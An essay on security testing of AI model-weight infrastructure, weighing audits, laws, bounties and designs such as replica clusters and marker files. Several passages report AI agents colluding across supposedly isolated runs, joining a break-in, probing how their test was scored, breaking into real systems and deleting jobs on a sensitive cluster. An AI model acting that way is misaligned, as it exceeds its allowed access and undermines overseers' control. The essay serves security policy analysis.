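On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. UA.News described it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. Neither description shows that the auditor will test weight security, and UA.News doesn't report that any audit has begun.

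An audit also might not include an attack. An auditor might check that Anthropic has a rule requiring two people to approve access to weights, and that the logs show two approvals for a sample of requests. Anthropic could pass both checks even if a thief could reach the files without making a request. For the accord to really test weight infrastructure, the auditor would need to hire people to attack it or have access to the results of such attacks.

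Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that can appoint members of its board, can also demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such an audit could cover the appendix on weight security, including the redacted caveats.

### Access to records

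Some outsiders may read confidential records but may not attack any systems. METR received an unredacted document for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It also received non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. So at least some reviewers can publish conclusions unfavorable to the company.

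The investigations of the Hugging Face break-in went further into the records. On August 26, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published reports alongside OpenAI's own. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that they seemed to want to understand how their test was scored. METR could hardly have learned this without logs of what the agents did and wrote, which OpenAI presumably had to provide.

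Records like these can reveal things a planned test might miss. The agents really tried to get through OpenAI's defenses, and no test scope had put any systems off limits. If the logs covered the research infrastructure, an investigator could trace which machines the agents entered, which credentials they found and whether any of those credentials gave access to stored weights.

But the logs show only the paths that the agents tried. If no agent looked for checkpoints, the logs can't show whether the checkpoint store would have kept an agent out. OpenAI would have to let someone try to break into the store to find out.

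Outsiders without an invitation get less information. Greg Casar and other members of Congress sent Anthropic questions about three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered. METR may learn more, because Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to work with the nonprofit on an independent review of the incidents.

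Even an investigator with full access depends on what the company recorded. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August Risk Report describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring didn't cover the agent. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses its sensitive clusters.

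## Should weight infrastructure be opened to outside researchers?

Letting the public attack the live systems that hold model weights would probably be a mistake. Neither the EU's code of practice for advanced AI nor the laws of California and Illinois require it. But most of the objections are much weaker if the tests use dummy weights, admit only vetted researchers, or leave the last steps to the company.

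### What public bodies ask for

The most detailed provisions are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code.

An appendix to the chapter recommends competitive bug bounties to encourage the public to test "public-facing endpoints", as appropriate to the risk. That term covers websites and APIs but not a checkpoint store on a private network, so the three companies' existing bounties fit the recommendation fairly well.

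For internal systems, the code recommends frequent red-teaming to check network and physical access controls, which a company's own employees can do. It recommends regular independent security reviews only if the company lacks the expertise itself. Companies may replace any of these measures with others that achieve the same objective. A company could therefore follow the code without ever letting an outsider attack its weight storage.

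HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company asked for bounties and red-teaming during the drafting of the code, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne had a commercial interest in the result.

The code does more to inform regulators. Companies must give the EU's AI Office any available reports from independent security reviews. They must also report any serious security breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days of finding out. The public gets at most a summary, without details that could weaken security.

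The separation between weight security and outside testing goes back at least to July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the US government (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the two subjects as separate items. To protect unreleased weights, companies would limit access to them, store them securely and watch for insider threats. Companies would also offer bounties, contests or prizes for weaknesses in AI systems, "such as unsafe behaviors", but neither item suggests that outsiders should test the protection around the weights.

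The sponsor of California's SB 53 said in a press release on the California State Senate website that the 2025 law codifies the companies' voluntary commitments. The law's main provisions cover weight security but don't mention bounties or penetration tests. According to the copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess their protections against catastrophic risks. They can redact details for security reasons but must explain what kind of information they removed and why. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out the framework.

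The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the part on weight security, and assesses the company's internal controls. The law gives the auditor access to "materials", which the company can insist on showing only at its own offices, but it doesn't give the auditor permission to attack any systems.

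Both laws require companies to comply with the frameworks they publish. If Anthropic wrote in its framework that outsiders would attack its checkpoint stores every year, it would have to let them, and the Illinois auditor would check that it had. But companies have little reason to make such a commitment.

Neither law ensures that even the government would hear about a theft. Both count unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone copied a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company would have nothing to report under this part of the definition.

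### The risks of opening live systems

A researcher testing a training cluster could crash a job, fill up a disk or lock out the engineers. If a cluster has 50,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, every idle hour costs $100,000, and the company also loses any work since the last checkpoint. The rules can forbid tests that interrupt daily operations, as HackerOne's *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?* suggests, but they can't prevent accidents. Anthropic's own agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, apparently by mistake. The best answer to this objection is to have researchers test a copy of the cluster.

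A thief could also pose as a researcher. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study of bounty economics, describes hackers as an organization's potential "enemies".

A thief could enroll in the program and, if caught, claim to be doing research. But thieves can attack without permission, and permission alone doesn't give them access to anything.

Permitting outside researchers to test weight infrastructure would give thieves cover. At present, the security team can treat any outsider's attempt to open a checkpoint store as an emergency. If hundreds of strangers had permission to try, the team would have to work out which attempts were thefts, and might respond more slowly. Researchers could register the accounts and addresses they use, so that the team could treat any other attempt as a theft, but a thief who had registered could still claim to be doing research.

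Outsiders would also learn how the company protects its weights. Even a list of the internal servers in scope would help a thief decide where to start. One answer is that good defenses should work even against someone who knows the design, because former employees know it too. But knowing the design could still save a thief weeks of exploration. A confidentiality agreement wouldn't stop someone who already plans to break the law.

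OpenAI and Anthropic would need their hosts' consent for many tests. AWS's rules already allow some of these tests, but Microsoft's ban on lateral movement is a bigger problem. Tests of any host's buildings and hardware would need a separate agreement.

The most serious objection is that a company can restart a crashed job but can't undo the theft of its weights. A program could find fifty flaws and still do more harm than good if one participant kept a copy of the model.

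The best reply is that a path to the weights is dangerous whether or not anyone has permission to look for it. Whether a program helps depends on four chances:

- p is the chance that a usable path to the weights exists
- t is the chance that a thief uses such a path this year, if nobody closes it
- f is the chance that the program finds the path and the company closes it before a thief uses it
- e is the chance that the program itself causes a theft.

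Without the program, the chance of a theft is p × t. With it, the chance is roughly

p × t × (1 − f) + e,

so the program makes the weights safer only if e is less than p × t × f. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 50 percent, t is 4 percent and f is 50 percent. The program then has to add less than one percentage point of risk:

0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.01.

A public bounty on live weight storage could easily fail this test. If researchers cannot reach real weights, e is close to zero, and a program is worthwhile even if it finds few flaws.

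### What outsiders could add

The main argument for wider access is that few outsiders seem to test the inner defenses. A company could reply that hired testers do this better than bounty hunters would, because they also report failed attacks. A bounty pays only for successful ones, so the company may never learn how many people attacked a defense and gave up.

But a hired team is small and has limited time, so a larger group might find weaknesses it missed. In the *StubZero* case, outsiders found what Google's own engineers had missed. There is a good case for using both a hired team and outside researchers.

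The other argument for opening the systems is that the public can't check the companies' claims, such as Anthropic's about its two-party controls. This argument is weaker, because the public wouldn't learn anything from a secret bounty either. A company could do more for public trust by publishing the results of the tests it commissions.

The EU's code contains a useful standard for such tests. It defines a non-state threat as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. A company could hire a team with these resources, let it try to reach a dummy checkpoint, and publish whether it succeeded. If several companies did this, outsiders could start to compare their security.

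### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has shown how a company can let the public study sensitive AI servers without letting anyone attack the live ones. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for the user's device. They run a larger model than the device does, according to The Stack's *Apple opens up new Private Cloud for security researchers*, so they must hold that model's weights.

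Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers early access to its tools for testing Private Cloud Compute, then released the tools to everyone in October 2024 (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). It also published a security guide and the source code of some components. Researchers can start a copy of the server software in a virtual machine on their own Mac, then inspect, modify and debug it (*Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities*, 2024). They can also check a log of software releases, which helps them confirm that they are studying the software Apple's servers run.

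The table combines the rewards reported by Fortune (2024), CyberInsider and The Stack when the program opened.

| What the researcher achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Runs any code with any permissions, without the user's knowledge | Up to $1,000,000 |
| Gets sensitive information about a user's requests outside the protected area | $250,000 |
| Gets a user's request data or other sensitive information outside the protected area | $150,000 |
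| Runs code that Apple hasn't verified | $100,000 |
| Finds an accidental data leak | From $50,000 |

The second and third rows are almost identical. They probably differ in where the attacker starts, since Maginative's *Apple Offers Up to $1 Million for Researchers to Find Vulnerabilities* reports that Apple separates attacks through user requests from those that need physical or internal access. Apple therefore pays for flaws that only an insider or an intruder could use, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties mostly don't pay for.

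The October 2024 coverage came too early to include any results. The program still seems to be open, since Apple's current bounty guidelines mention the PCC server software.

PCC resembles an inference server much more than a training cluster. Apple designed it not to store users' requests, as SC Media's *Apple publishes its 1st-ever Virtual Research Environment for Private Cloud Compute* explains, and Apple mainly pays researchers for breaking that kind of privacy promise, not for copying the model. A training cluster has to store checkpoints, and its engineers need accounts to make constant code changes. A developer could probably publish a similar environment for its inference software, but that would leave the staff accounts and checkpoint storage untested.

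### The US Defense Department's bounties

The US Department of Defense has gone further than Apple by letting vetted outsiders test live systems. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, covered a few public websites in spring 2016 and excluded critical systems. Hack the Army followed later that year and drew 371 participants, who reported 118 valid flaws and earned about $100,000.

One researcher combined two flaws, neither very serious alone, to get from the Army's public recruitment site to an internal department website that should have required special credentials. The Army learned about this path because the researcher followed it to the internal site. The same kind of path could lead from an AI company's public website to its weights.

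In April 2018, the department invited a small group of trusted researchers to attack the Defense Travel System, which its employees use to book official trips. Nineteen people found 65 valid flaws and earned $78,650. That October, the department hired HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Synack to run more private bounties, including some on sensitive internal systems.

The travel system is a web application with a login page, so it has little in common technically with a training cluster. But it held personal data about military staff, which, like model weights, couldn't be recovered once stolen. The department evidently thought vetting made the risk acceptable. AI companies might reasonably decide otherwise for their weights, because a thief needs only one copy to get everything of value.

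### Four partial designs

A company can allow outside testing without offering a public bounty on its live systems. The table compares four designs with tighter limits.

| Design | What it would test | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A replica cluster with dummy weights | Software, network layout and access rules that match the real cluster | Mistakes in the real cluster alone, and the people who guard it |
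| A marker file in place of real weights | Real permissions, alarms and staff responses | Whether terabytes could leave unnoticed, if the file is small |
| A vetted private tier | Whatever the company allows, including what an intruder could do next | Ideas from everyone outside the tier |
| A published reward for any proven path to weight storage | Public systems and their connections to internal ones | Inner defenses, unless the company follows the path itself |

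Google runs its kvmCTF contest on a server with nothing to steal, and a replica would extend that idea from one machine to a whole cluster. The dummy weights could be files of random numbers with the same format and size as a real checkpoint. The replica wouldn't need thousands of accelerators, since most controls on storage and accounts work the same way in a small cluster.

The main problem is keeping the replica up to date. An engineer might give someone temporary access to the real cluster and forget to revoke it, and the replica wouldn't have this mistake. Suppose the replica shares 80 percent of the real cluster's flaws and researchers find half of those in time. Then f is 0.4, and the program reduces the chance of a theft in the earlier example from 2 to 1.2 percent. The company could increase the share of flaws the two clusters have in common by building both automatically from the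 same configuration files.

A marker file avoids the problem because it sits in the real environment. The company puts a long random string in a file and pays anyone who can report the string. The file needs the same protection as real weights, or the test proves little. Anyone who reaches the marker could probably also reach any real weights stored beside it, so it would be safer to put the marker in a separate store with the same permissions, keys and alarms but no real weights. A very large marker file would also test the limits on outgoing data.

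A marker in a live environment still isn't suitable for the general public, so the company would need to vet the researchers. Private bounties usually select people by reputation, according to ITPro's *Should your business start a bug bounty program?*, but a good record of finding bugs doesn't prove that someone would turn down a large bribe. Suppose that each approved researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one is dishonest is

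1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 percent.

The risk is about 1 percent in a group of ten. A small tier is therefore much safer, but it loses some of the variety that makes a bounty useful. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet researchers for their jailbreak programs, but they would need stricter checks for this work.

The published reward is the easiest design to introduce because it doesn't give anyone new access. A researcher would find a flaw in a permitted system, stop as the current rules require, and explain why it might lead to the weights. The company would then follow the path itself and pay the full reward if the path reached weight storage. This would fix a weakness in the current incentives, especially at Google, where a model file counts as "other data". The researcher couldn't check the company's findings, so the company would have to report them honestly. An outside reviewer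 could settle disputes.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could offer such a reward now, while they prepare a marker test for a small vetted team. The reward would encourage outsiders to look for the first step toward the weights, and the marker test could show whether each company would stop a thief who had already taken that step.
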